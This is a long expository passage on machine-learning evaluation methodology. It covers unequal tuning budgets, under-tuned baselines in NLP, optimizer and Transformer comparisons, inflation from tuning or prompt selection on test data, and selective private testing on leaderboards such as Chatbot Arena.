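Few groups can run 1,500 trials. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues applied their measure of expected validation performance to several published comparisons to see what happens at ordinary tuning budgets.

They began with the task of sorting film reviews into five grades. They ran 50 random trials of logistic regression, a simple method that weighs the words in a review, and 50 of a convolutional neural network. With fewer than ten trials, logistic regression had the higher expected score, but the neural network overtook it with more. After 50 trials, the best validation accuracy was 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the neural network. The crossover may not be stable. When the same group ran 100 trials each of the neural network and a linear model for its 2021 paper, the neural network led at every budget. Comparing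 the models at equal numbers of trials also favors the neural network, because each of its trials took 39 seconds on a graphics processor, while a trial of logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, so 25 of them fit into the same time.

The next comparison involved ELMo, a pretrained network that represents each word according to its context. Peters and colleagues had found in 2019 that freezing ELMo's weights worked better than fine-tuning them. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues repeated the comparison on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and measured the budget in computing time.

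| Method | Time per trial | Best validation accuracy, 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed word vectors, no ELMo | 27 minutes | 87.6 |
| ELMo, frozen | 1.9 hours | 91.4 |
| ELMo, fine-tuned | 4.5 hours | 92.2 |

With very little computing time, leaving ELMo out gave the best expected score. With about six hours to one day, freezing ELMo was best, as Peters and colleagues had found, and with ten days, fine-tuning it was best. One day is enough for about twelve trials with ELMo frozen but only five with fine-tuning. Peters and colleagues' conclusion was sound for a budget of up to about a day, but it is misleading as a general comparison of the two methods.

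Another case is SciTail, a dataset for judging whether one sentence supports another. Its creators had compared their own model with three others and found that theirs scored best. Random search needed about 20 trials to match their model's published score in expectation, but only two to match that of the simplest baseline, which counts overlapping words. With larger budgets, every model substantially beat its published score, and which model scored best depended on the budget, although the neural models' scores stayed close. The published baselines had therefore been under-tuned.

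An unreported tuning budget can be very large. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues needed 18 GPU days of random search before the expected score of BiDAF, a widely used model for the SQuAD questions, reached the published one. The BiDAF paper gave no tuning budget. Dodge and colleagues suspect that BiDAF's developers combined experience with extensive manual tuning, which might have taken less computing than random search but would be hard for others to repeat.

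### When an unequal budget still settles the matter

Researchers seldom know both tuning budgets exactly, and they can rarely make them equal. *Show Your Work* gives a one-sided rule for such cases. Suppose one group tunes method A with 20 trials and another tunes method B with 200. If A scores higher, the result holds, because more trials for A could only have widened its lead. If B scores higher, B may be the better method, the extra 180 trials may explain its lead, or both.

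The paper's example is the LSTM that Melis and colleagues tuned with 1,500 trials. If a new architecture beats this LSTM after only 50 trials, there is strong reason to think it is better, but if it loses, it might have won with more trials.

The rule holds strictly only for validation scores, since the test score of the chosen run may rise or fall with more trials. Method A can also win through a lucky seed, so its lead has to be larger than the run-to-run noise. With these qualifications, the rule is useful because it only requires knowing which method had more tuning, not the exact budgets. In a paper that proposes a new method, that method has usually had more tuning.

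### Transformer modifications

Retesting every method with one fixed recipe may favor the baseline. Researchers have proposed many changes to the Transformer, the 2017 design behind almost all current language models. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt dozens of these changes in one codebase. They kept the hyperparameters fixed and matched either the number of weights or the amount of computation where they could. They pretrained each variant at about 223 million weights, fine-tuned it on three tasks, and separately trained it from scratch on translation.

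Most of the changes did not help. Most of those that did either were small, such as a different activation function (the formula applied to each unit's output), made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

Narang and colleagues tested whether a modification would have done better with its own hyperparameters, using the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Its pretraining loss after 65,536 steps was 2.40, against 2.182 for the ordinary Transformer. They tried 25 other configurations. Only two improved on 2.40, and the better one reached 2.265, closing about three fifths of the gap. The successful settings made the model slightly larger and cut the number of repetitions from 16 to 2,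 which removed much of what was distinctive about the design.

They also argued that a useful change should work without special tuning, and that if tuning were the problem, a few of the modifications should have happened to work well with the default settings. The first argument is a reasonable standard for engineers, who want changes they can drop in, but it doesn't show which design is better when both are well tuned. The shared settings came from T5, an existing model close to the ordinary Transformer, so the baseline benefited from earlier work. By the one-sided rule, a win under these conditions is strong evidence for a modification, while a loss is ambiguous. SwiGLU, one of the winning activation functions, lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789 and has since become a standard component.

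Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer ideas and a baseline that already included SwiGLU. They tested 19 modifications (their count of 20 includes the baseline) in models with 1.2 billion weights and averaged the scores on 12 tests. The baseline's average had a standard deviation of 0.21 points across three seeds. Six modifications scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven fell in between.

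With 19 comparisons, chance alone should produce some apparent winners. Two improvements remained after a correction for this. HybridNorm rearranges the steps that keep a network's internal values in range, and Softpick lets a model give some words no attention. HybridNorm models with three billion weights then failed to train with any of three seeds.

Even Softpick's result is weaker than it looks, because the correction treated the standard deviation as known although it came from only three runs. A test that uses three seeds each of Softpick and the baseline gives a p-value of 0.0053, which becomes 0.10 when multiplied by the 19 comparisons. Softpick probably helps, since all three of its runs beat all three baseline runs, but the improvement is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

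The results from larger models cast some doubt on the main finding. Zhao and colleagues also trained seven promising modifications to completion at three billion weights, and all seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points, more than four times the standard deviation at the smaller size. That could mean that several of the modifications do transfer, or that the one baseline run at that size, which all seven comparisons share, was unlucky.

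Zhao and colleagues did not tune any method separately, arguing that this would bring back the problem they wanted to remove. Unequal tuning would have done so, but they could have avoided the problem by giving every method the same search, as Melis and colleagues did, though this would have taken many times more compute. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a different recipe might have let HybridNorm train at the larger size.

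### Faster than AdamW

The clearest recent case of an under-tuned baseline comes from optimizers, the algorithms that adjust the weights during training. AdamW has been the usual choice for language models for years, and many papers have proposed replacements that supposedly train a model up to twice as fast. Speed here is measured by how much training text a model needs to reach a given loss, so training twice as fast means needing half as much text.

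In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined the AdamW baseline that many of these papers used, which came from the 2020 recipe for GPT-3. For a model of about 100 million weights, they found that changing only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double the speed while being no better than properly tuned AdamW.

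Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten rival optimizers in six settings, with models of up to 520 million weights. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept the best value, and repeated the process until nothing improved. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The best rivals, which include Muon and Soap, adjust whole matrices of weights together instead of one weight at a time. They were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW for small models and about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion weights, where they needed roughly 9% less training text. The 1.1 figure is less certain than the others because the hyperparameters were extrapolated from smaller models instead of tuned at that size.

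Shared settings can also put the new method at a disadvantage. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimizer, so giving both the same value handicaps one of them. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers, warns about both errors. It recommends comparable tuning budgets and lists nine things to tune for AdamW alone, from the learning rate to the numerical precision.

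Studies that tuned every optimizer carefully still disagreed about which was best. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models in roughly 30,000 GPU hours. At 720 million weights, AdEMAMix and MARS, which adjust each weight separately, performed best, whereas Wen and colleagues had found Muon clearly faster than MARS.

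Wen and colleagues trace most of the disagreement to the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Most papers would not count choosing a batch size as tuning. Semenov and colleagues used batches of about 20,000 or 130,000 tokens in their most thorough searches, while Wen and colleagues never used fewer than 400,000. Small batches give noisier updates, which favours methods such as MARS that average out the noise. The batch sizes were closer in the larger experiments, but there Semenov and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, partly carried over from smaller models, while Wen and colleagues found the best values at 0.004 to 0.008. This is only one side's explanation, and Wen and colleagues call their investigation of it initial.

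Semenov and colleagues also show that a small setting can change which optimizer does best. The original version of Muon did worse than AdamW in their small-batch tests, but a version that applies weight decay to all the weights was the best optimizer in the shortest of those runs. When they retuned one of AdamW's averaging settings for longer training, the widely used value of 0.95 gave worse results than 0.999.

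### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Mosbach and colleagues' BERT experiments were in effect a retuning study too, because Mixout no longer outperformed plain fine-tuning once they had fixed the original recipe.

There is less evidence of this kind for reinforcement learning, which trains a language model by rewarding good answers. A common method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Zhu and colleagues reported in 2025 that a variant which only penalises wrong answers did better in mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared that variant, its opposite and ordinary GRPO on science questions, with either 8 or 1,024 training examples, and found about the same accuracy for all three. The two results conflict, but this does not show that tuning produced the earlier lead, because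 the subjects differed and the later experiment was not designed to compare tuning budgets.

### Equal trials are not always equal tuning

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues doubt that giving each method the same number of trials makes comparisons fair in general, because methods differ in how many hyperparameters they have, how well people already understand them and how long each trial takes.

Suppose that half of each hyperparameter's search range is good, and that a run does well only if all its values are good. With two hyperparameters, a random trial succeeds one time in four, and 20 trials will almost certainly include a success. With five, a trial succeeds one time in 32, and 20 trials include a success only 47% of the time. If each method gets 20 trials, a method with five hyperparameters could be better than one with two and still lose about half of their comparisons.

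Experience with a model matters as much as the number of settings tried. After years of use, people know roughly which learning rates suit an LSTM and search a narrow range around them, but they can't do this for a new architecture. This can favour the baseline, whereas under-tuning the baseline favours the new method. Measuring the tuning budget in computing time instead of trials helps when the methods need different amounts of computation per trial, as with ELMo, but then the result depends on how efficient the code is.

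Whether it is fair to give every method the same number of tuning trials depends on the question. A hospital that can run only 20 trials needs to know which method will do better after 20, so a method that is hard to tune is worse for its purposes. A researcher who wants to know which design can perform better should tune each one until it stops improving, as Melis and colleagues did, even if one takes three times as many trials as another.

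### How much of a gain tuning can explain

Under-tuned baselines do not account for every improvement. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, gave AI agents 20 scientific benchmarks, none of them language tasks, and asked them to beat the best published models. Each agent had eight GPUs for 12 hours and could change anything about the model and its training. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, improved the scores by 10.4% on average.

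To find out how much of this came from tuning, Zhong and colleagues repeated six benchmarks with the same agent and budget, but let the agent search only over the existing hyperparameters. The table gives the percentage improvement over their reproduction of the published method. The figures for the unrestricted agent are means of four runs.

| Benchmark | Had the original paper tuned the method? | Unrestricted agent | Tuning only |
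|---|---|---|---|
| DART-Eval (DNA) | No | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | No | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| ATAT (astronomy) | Yes | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | Yes | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | Yes | 45.9 | 4.3 |
| PFDelta (power grids) | Yes | 47.9 | 4.6 |

Tuning alone recovered a little under half of the gain on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, whose original papers had used fixed hyperparameters. It recovered only about a tenth on CheMixHub, Mars-Bench and PFDelta, whose original papers had searched for good settings. The total gain on ATAT was too small to divide up. In absolute terms, however, tuning gained more on Mars-Bench and PFDelta than on DART-Eval and TIDMAD. Its share was smaller on Mars-Bench and PFDelta mainly because the agent found much larger improvements there by other means. Six benchmarks, with a single tuning-only figure for each, are not enough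 to settle whether tuning helps most where nobody has tuned before.

On Mars-Bench the agent replaced the object-detection component with a different design. On PFDelta it rewrote the loss function so that training minimized the benchmark's metric, but it did this in only two of the four runs. Those two runs improved the score by about 65%, and the other two improved it by about 30%. A search over learning rates and layer sizes could not have made either change.

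## Tuning on the data used for the reported score

Equal tuning budgets do not prevent inflated scores if a group picks its best trial on the same examples it uses for the published score. The inflation comes from keeping the highest-scoring trial, so it can occur even when every model trains only on training data and the evaluation program scores the answers correctly.

Suppose a group tries 30 hyperparameter settings, and each gives a classifier that is right on 70% of new sentences. On a test set of 500 sentences, each classifier's score would have a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.0 points, due to chance. If the classifiers made their mistakes independently, the best of the 30 would score about 4 points too high, and the group would report about 74% for a method that gets 70%.

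Real searches inflate scores less than this. Classifiers trained for the same task tend to miss the same sentences, so their scores rise and fall together and picking the highest one gains less. Some settings are also truly better than others, so the trial that scores highest on the test set is often the one that would have scored highest on the validation set.

NLP researchers often tune on GLUE's validation set and publish scores from it because the official test answers are private. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, give BERT and its successor RoBERTa as examples. BERT's developers restarted training several times on the smaller tasks and kept the model that did best on the validation set. RoBERTa's recipe is to keep the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and report that accuracy.

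### 36,000 models chosen two ways

Fregonara and colleagues measured how much this matters on five benchmarks. Three are the GLUE tasks RTE, MRPC and CoLA, one is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs to sort into ten classes, and one is MNIST-1D, a small artificial dataset for controlled experiments. They tested eight models on each benchmark and ran 30 searches per model. Each search had these steps:

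1. Draw new training, validation and test sets from a common pool of examples.
2. Draw 30 hyperparameter settings at random, including the seed, and train a model with each.
3. Score all 30 models on both the validation set and the test set.
4. Pick the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score, and subtract the first one's test score from the second's.

The difference is the inflation, which can't be negative because the second model has the highest test score of the 30. The table shows the results in points of accuracy. The last column shows how much the test score of the model chosen on validation data varies across the 30 searches, as a standard deviation averaged over the eight models.

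| Benchmark | Average inflation | Range over the eight models | Standard deviation between searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 1.80 | 1.26 – 2.81 | 2.26 |
| MRPC | 1.28 | 0.99 – 1.58 | 1.34 |
| CoLA | 0.62 | 0.20 – 0.85 | 0.88 |
| MNIST-1D | 1.13 | 0.72 – 1.56 | 2.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.08 – 0.18 | 0.25 |

RTE had only about 509 test examples. Thirty equally good models making independent mistakes on them would have inflated the score by about 4.2 points, more than twice the measured 1.80. On CIFAR-10 the inflation was exactly zero in 48% of searches, nearly always because both rules picked the same model.

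In 35 of the 40 model-benchmark combinations, the inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between searches. The exceptions were four models on MRPC and one on RTE, where it reached 1.25 standard deviations. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the inflation is mild compared with ordinary variability.

That comparison makes the inflation look more harmless than it is. Their standard deviation covers new data splits and new hyperparameter draws as well as new seeds, so it is a large value to compare the inflation with. Averaging over repeats also reduces random variation but not the inflation, which always raises the score. With 30 searches, the standard error of the average on RTE is about 0.4 points, and the inflation is more than four times that.

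The extra accuracy did not carry over to new data. Fregonara and colleagues scored the selected CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1, a separate collection of 2,000 similar photographs. The models chosen on validation data averaged 86.16%, and those chosen on test data 86.12%.

### When the ranking survives

An inflated score distorts a comparison most when only one side has it. Fregonara and colleagues compared each model's average score after tuning on test data with its rivals' averages after tuning on validation data. Eighteen of the 40 models overtook at least one rival that way. On RTE, BERT rose from fifth place to third because its inflated average of 69.60 was higher than the averages of two models that had ranked above it, 68.53 and 68.35.

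When every model was tuned on test data, only two of the 40 moved up the rankings, one on MRPC and one on CoLA. Each swapped places with the model directly above it, and the gaps were 0.30 and 0.14 points, far smaller than the standard deviations. The best model stayed the best on all five benchmarks.

The ranking held because tuning on test data inflated every model's score by nearly the same amount. On RTE, the strongest model gained 1.26 points and the weakest 2.81. On RTE and MRPC, a model that scored one point higher than another when tuned on validation data scored, on average, only about 0.91 points higher when tuned on test data. Tuning on test data therefore makes the weaker models look slightly closer to the best ones.

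These rankings also use averages over 30 searches, whereas most papers run one search per model. Within a single search, tuning every model on test data instead of validation data reordered 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 model pairs, depending on the benchmark. Two separate searches that both tuned on validation data disagreed more, on 2.5 to 7.2 pairs.

Fregonara and colleagues do not endorse tuning on test data. They call it unfair to compare a test-tuned model with a validation-tuned one, and they want researchers who tune on test data to say so. They claim that test-tuned results can still be compared with one another.

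### Unequal budgets and searches that learn

That claim holds under the experiment's conditions, where every model got the same 30 trials and random search chose the settings. Published comparisons often meet neither condition.

When two equally good methods each report their best test score, the one with more tuning trials is expected to score higher. With 100 trials against five, its expected lead is 1.35 standard deviations if all the settings are equally good. This advantage would disappear from the test scores if both groups chose their settings on validation data. Fregonara and colleagues ran 100 trials, but they used only one model and enlarged the test set from about 736 to 10,000 examples at the same time, so their result cannot show how a bigger budget affects a ranking.

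A search that learns from test scores is more dangerous than one that draws its settings in advance. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, prove a bound that helps to explain why. They study methods that adjust a language model by proposing a change, checking whether it beats the best model so far, and using the answer to choose the next proposal. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so after b comparisons the search could have arrived at any of 2^b models. A guarantee about the final score has to cover all of them. With s test examples, the score will be within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ as long as

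b ≤ (ln δ + 2sε²) / ln 2 − 1

For 2,000 examples, a margin of five points and 95% confidence, this bound allows nine comparisons. If the settings are fixed beforehand, n trials can produce only n models, and the same type of bound allows 550 comparisons. These are worst-case guarantees, and real searches usually overfit far less, but the contrast still applies to a researcher who looks at the test score, changes something and tries again.

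Such a search also has plenty of room to inflate scores. When Fregonara and colleagues trained their models directly on the test examples, the GLUE models scored between 98.9% and 100%, 14 to 41 points above their uncontaminated scores. Random search achieved at most a tenth of that gain.

*Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, by Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, divides the excess of a validation score over the test score into two parts, one from picking the highest of many scores and one from the tuner adapting to the validation examples. On 64 datasets, larger validation sets reduced the first part, but the second could persist. Bayesian optimization had a larger excess than random search, although its models did slightly better on the test set. A score reported on the tuning data includes this excess, so a Bayesian tuner would probably inflate results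 more than the random search in the 2026 experiment did.

### When tuning makes the model worse

The chance variation that inflates a score can also lead a search to choose a worse model. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning. Their experiments tune on validation data and evaluate on a separate test set, so the reported test score is fair. But when overtuning occurs, the search has replaced a better setting it had already found with one that happened to score higher on the validation set.

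They measure it by tracking the test error of the setting with the lowest validation error so far. Suppose a search replaces its best setting three times, and the test errors of the four settings are 20%, 16%, 15% and 17%. The overtuning is two percentage points, the difference between the last setting and the third. The largest improvement over the first setting was five points, from 20% to 15%, so the relative overtuning is 2/5, or 0.4. If the last setting had a test error of 21%, the relative overtuning would be 6/5, or 1.2. Any value above 1 means that the search ended with a worse model than it started with.

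Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven public collections of searches, mostly on tabular data, not text. Among the searches that improved the test result by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1), about 60% showed no overtuning, and 10% ended worse than the first or default setting. These figures exclude the 38.5% of searches that improved less than that, because dividing by a tiny improvement gives meaningless ratios. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches had some, and over 15% ended worse than the first or default setting.

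More data reduced overtuning, and so did cross-validation, which averages the validation score over several splits of the data. Longer searches made overtuning more likely, but the effect levelled off. The two Bayesian tuners tested had 9% and 21% higher odds of overtuning than random search, but when they did overtune, the relative size of the overtuning was about a quarter smaller. Adaptive search therefore doesn't seem to choose worse models, and its main risk in a results table is an inflated score.

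### Choosing among prompts

Groups that work with an already trained language model often tune the prompt, meaning the instructions and worked examples that come before each question. They can test dozens of prompts without retraining the model, and the best prompt's score is subject to the same winner's curse.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) first shows this in a simulation where all the candidates are equally good and each answers 500 questions. The reported score was right on average with one candidate, but the best score of 50 candidates was 4.3 points too high. The usual 95% confidence interval around that best score contained the true value only 49.3% of the time, and every interval that missed was too high. Widening the interval would be a poor remedy, because it is centred on the wrong number.

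Zhang and colleagues then ran real prompt searches on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They used eleven open-weight models with both random search and DSPy, software in which the language model itself writes candidate instructions. Each search used 100 questions and one of four budgets, from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens, which gives 44 cases for each pairing of subject and search method. They kept a shortlist of ten prompts from each random search and six from each DSPy search, and used more than a thousand fresh questions to report the result.

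The simplest way to report is to score the whole shortlist on the fresh questions and publish the highest accuracy. The questions were new to the search, but they now do two jobs, choosing the winner and supplying its score. Zhang and colleagues propose a procedure called SIREN that keeps the jobs apart:

1. Freeze the shortlist when the search ends.
2. Split the fresh questions at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
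3. Score every prompt on the scoring half and give prompt k the weight exp(sₖ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), where sₖ is its accuracy as a fraction. Better prompts get more weight.
4. Score every prompt on the held-out half and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with ten random splits and average the ten results.

For the confidence interval, they calculate how much each question contributed to the final number, through both the weights and the held-out scores. They then randomly reweight these contributions 2,000 times and measure how much the result varies, without rerunning the search.

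The table compares the two ways of reporting. The error is the average difference, in points, from a reference score. The verdict is whether the tuned prompts beat the model's default prompt, and it counts as right if it agrees with the reference.

| Subject and search | Top scorer: error | Top scorer: right verdicts | SIREN: error | SIREN: right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | 21 of 44 | −0.01 | 42 of 44 |
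| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | 33 of 44 | −0.05 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | 15 of 44 | +0.08 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | 40 of 44 | −0.20 | 40 of 44 |

In one of the mathematics cases, Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% with its default prompt. After a DSPy search with 1.5 million tokens, the top prompt scored 21.4%, an apparent gain of 1.8 points, but the reference score was 19.3%, a loss of 0.3 points.

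### How much of that error was selection

A good part of the error in the table comes from how the reference score is defined, not from the winner's curse. The reference follows SIREN's own rule, which averages over the shortlist using the weights in step 3, and those weights are almost equal. If ten prompts score between 30% and 40%, the best gets a weight of about 10.5% and the worst about 9.5%. The reference is therefore close to the average accuracy of the whole shortlist, so the best prompt's accuracy would look like an overestimate even if it were measured perfectly.

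Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the errors mix the two causes, and they repeated the analysis with a separate target for each way of reporting. The average error was then 0.22 points for the top scorer and 0.24 for SIREN, and both gave the right verdict in 165 of the 176 cases. This second comparison unfairly favors the top scorer because it treats the questions used as the whole population, and so ignores the possibility that they happened to suit the winning prompt.

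A third method in the paper gives a better estimate of the winner's curse. It picks the best prompt on one half of the questions, scores it on the other half, and averages over ten splits. The rule is still to use the best prompt, but selection no longer inflates its score. The top scorer's errors exceed this method's by 0.81 and 0.76 points in mathematics and by 0.73 and 0.93 in law. Choosing on only half the questions is less reliable, so these differences probably overstate the effect of selection a little. Selection therefore accounts for less than one point in each row of the table, and for less than half of the 1.85-point error averaged over all four rows.

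The count of 15 right verdicts out of 44 needs the same correction. In the other 29 cases, the top prompt's score led to a different verdict from the shortlist average. A company that will use only its top prompt may have been right to prefer it to the default. In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues reran the whole search ten times for one model on the law questions. The prompt the search returned averaged 35.2% on separate questions, against 34.4% for the weighted mixture, but the test was too small to establish which was better.

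Splitting the questions is still worthwhile, because it removes the winner's curse and takes almost no extra work when the answers already exist. But a group that plans to use its best prompt should report that prompt's held-out score, which SIREN's default weights do not produce.

### Test sets that a whole field reuses

Selection also happens across research groups. Even if no group tunes on a test set, hundreds of papers may report scores on it, and researchers build on the ideas that scored well. Two large studies from 2019 looked for the resulting overfitting and found little.

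Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test photographs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger image benchmark, following the original instructions as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They divide such a drop into three parts:

- the adaptivity gap, which is how far tuning to the old test set makes a model's error there too low
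- the distribution gap, the difference in difficulty between the old and new kinds of photograph
- random sampling error, at most about one point for 10,000 photographs

To separate the first two, they compared models from different years. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so their accuracy should have fallen most if reuse had caused the drop, but it fell least. The best CIFAR-10 model went from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older network went from 93.0% to 84.9%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder and that reuse was an unlikely cause. When they used only the easiest candidate photographs, ImageNet accuracy returned almost to its original level.

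Their argument rules out inflation that grows from year to year. It cannot rule out inflation that raises every model's score equally, because that would look the same as harder photographs. Fregonara and colleagues found roughly this kind of inflation when all models were tuned on test data. The ImageNet models kept almost the same order, but their accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 21% to 83%. Among the leaders, the first-placed model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, with both at 72.2%. This evidence cannot confirm a lead as small as a few tenths of a point, which is the kind that best-of-N reporting produces.

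*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions, in which contestants see live scores on one part of the test data and a hidden part decides the final ranking. The public and final rankings agreed well, with little evidence of substantial overfitting. *The Ladder* (2015) had earlier proposed a rule that limits what a public leaderboard reveals to people who submit repeatedly. Replaying 1,785 submissions to one Kaggle contest under this rule gave nearly the same rankings as Kaggle's own, so there had been little overfitting to prevent.

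The evidence is thinner for language tasks. *MS MARCO* (2021), about a benchmark for search engines, compared system rankings on a public leaderboard of 5,793 queries with rankings on a private set of 45. The top public system ranked fourth on average on the private set by one metric and third by another. That could be a sign of overfitting, but with 45 queries the order of the top few systems is mostly noise.

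Test sets for today's language models are often much smaller than those in the reassuring studies. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest built on abstract reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on one hidden set of 100 tasks and had acknowledged the risk of overfitting. At 50% accuracy, luck gives a score on 100 tasks a standard deviation of 5 points, compared with half a point on the 10,000 photographs in CIFAR-10's original test set. A repeated search can therefore gain about ten times as much from luck on the puzzles.

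## Leaderboards that show only the chosen submission

Many benchmark organisers keep the test answers private and score submissions themselves, which stops researchers from scoring every trial on the test set themselves. Researchers still decide which of their models to submit, and some leaderboards let them see a score before deciding whether to make it public. A typical leaderboard lists each system's name and test score, but not the tuning budget, the number of earlier attempts or the validation scores of models the developers held back.

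### A tenth of a percent on GLUE

GLUE's public leaderboard ranked systems by their average score over nine tasks. In the years after BERT, the leading systems differed by about a tenth of a percent. One follow-up to BERT reported the best of 20 or 100 runs that started from different random weights.

Seed noise alone could produce a gap of that size. Even with Mosbach and colleagues' improved recipe, BERT's score on RTE, one of the nine tasks, had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. A change of that size moves the nine-task average by 0.3 points, three times the gap between the leaders. They measured this on a small validation set, and scores on GLUE's larger test set probably vary less, but the other eight tasks also add noise.

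Going from 20 initialisations to 100 raises the expected best validation score from 1.9 to 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Little of that gain carries over to a private test set unless some runs fail outright, as they often did with BERT's original recipe. Readers of the leaderboard cannot correct for the gain unless they know how many initialisations each team tried.

### From votes to a score

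Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and then Arena, ranks language models by its visitors' votes rather than against an answer key. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models that the site chooses, and votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote.

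A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a score R such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models with equal scores each win half of their battles with each other. A model with a 10-point lead wins 51.4% of them, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%.

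The scores have sampling error because each model receives a limited number of votes. For evenly matched models, the standard error after n votes is about 347/√n points, which is 11.0 after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. These errors matter because neighbouring models have similar scores. A sample of results in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking software, includes seven consecutive models within 18 points of each other. Arena accounts for confidence intervals when it assigns ranks, so models it cannot separate may share a rank.

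### Twenty-seven variants before Llama 4

Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. Arena collects votes, tells the company the result privately and removes the model. The company can then release the variant that did best, and the public sees only that one.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated how much companies used this option. Their audit covered 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers. Arena removes private battles from the data it publishes, so they collected 5,864 battles from the website between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. To avoid disturbing the rankings, they voted only for ties. Arena also discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity.

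*The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes 10 private model variants to Google, 7 to Amazon and 27 to Meta in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models. It found none from academic laboratories. Another 16 Meta variants appeared only on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. The abstract of the conference version does not name Meta, but it adds that the company made one model public after testing 27, and that this model entered the leaderboard in second place.

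The attributions depend on the models' replies about their own identity, which can be wrong. Some of Arena's own experimental models replied that they were ChatGPT. Seven of the 27 Meta variants had nearly identical code names, unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, and Singh and colleagues identified each from one to four replies. Since anyone can download and adapt Llama, a model that identifies itself as Llama could come from another developer. On the other hand, Singh and colleagues could not identify the makers of 14 further models, and a sample of about 150 battles a day will miss some variants. The three months also coincided with Meta's launch, so another company might have topped the list in a different quarter.

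In its public reply, Arena did not dispute the count of 27, but it disagreed about how much a company gains from so many attempts.

### How many points the best of N adds

Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tests up to 50 variants with an average score of 1200 and publishes the best. They generated battles, fitted the Bradley–Terry model and recorded the highest score. They report a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants in the text beside the figure and in an appendix, but about 100 points for 10 variants in the summary of findings. These results cannot come from the same simulation, because the best of 20 variants has a higher expected score than the best of 10.

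The summary is probably left over from an earlier draft. In its technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena criticised a figure that showed a 100-point gain for 20 variants. According to the note, the simulation drew numbers from a normal distribution instead of using the Bradley–Terry model, so the result depended entirely on the spread that Singh and colleagues had chosen.

The result depends on the spread of the scores. Neither the summary nor the text beside the figure gives this spread, but dividing each gain by the expected maximum of N standard normal draws recovers the standard deviation it implies. The table also includes Arena's estimate for identical variants, whose scores differ only because of chance in the votes.

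| Stated gain | Variants | Source | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 10 | Singh and colleagues, summary | 65 points |
| 100 points | 20 | Figure criticised by Arena | 54 points |
| 50 points | 20 | Singh and colleagues, figure text and appendix | 27 points |
| 11 points | 50 | Arena's reply | 5 points |

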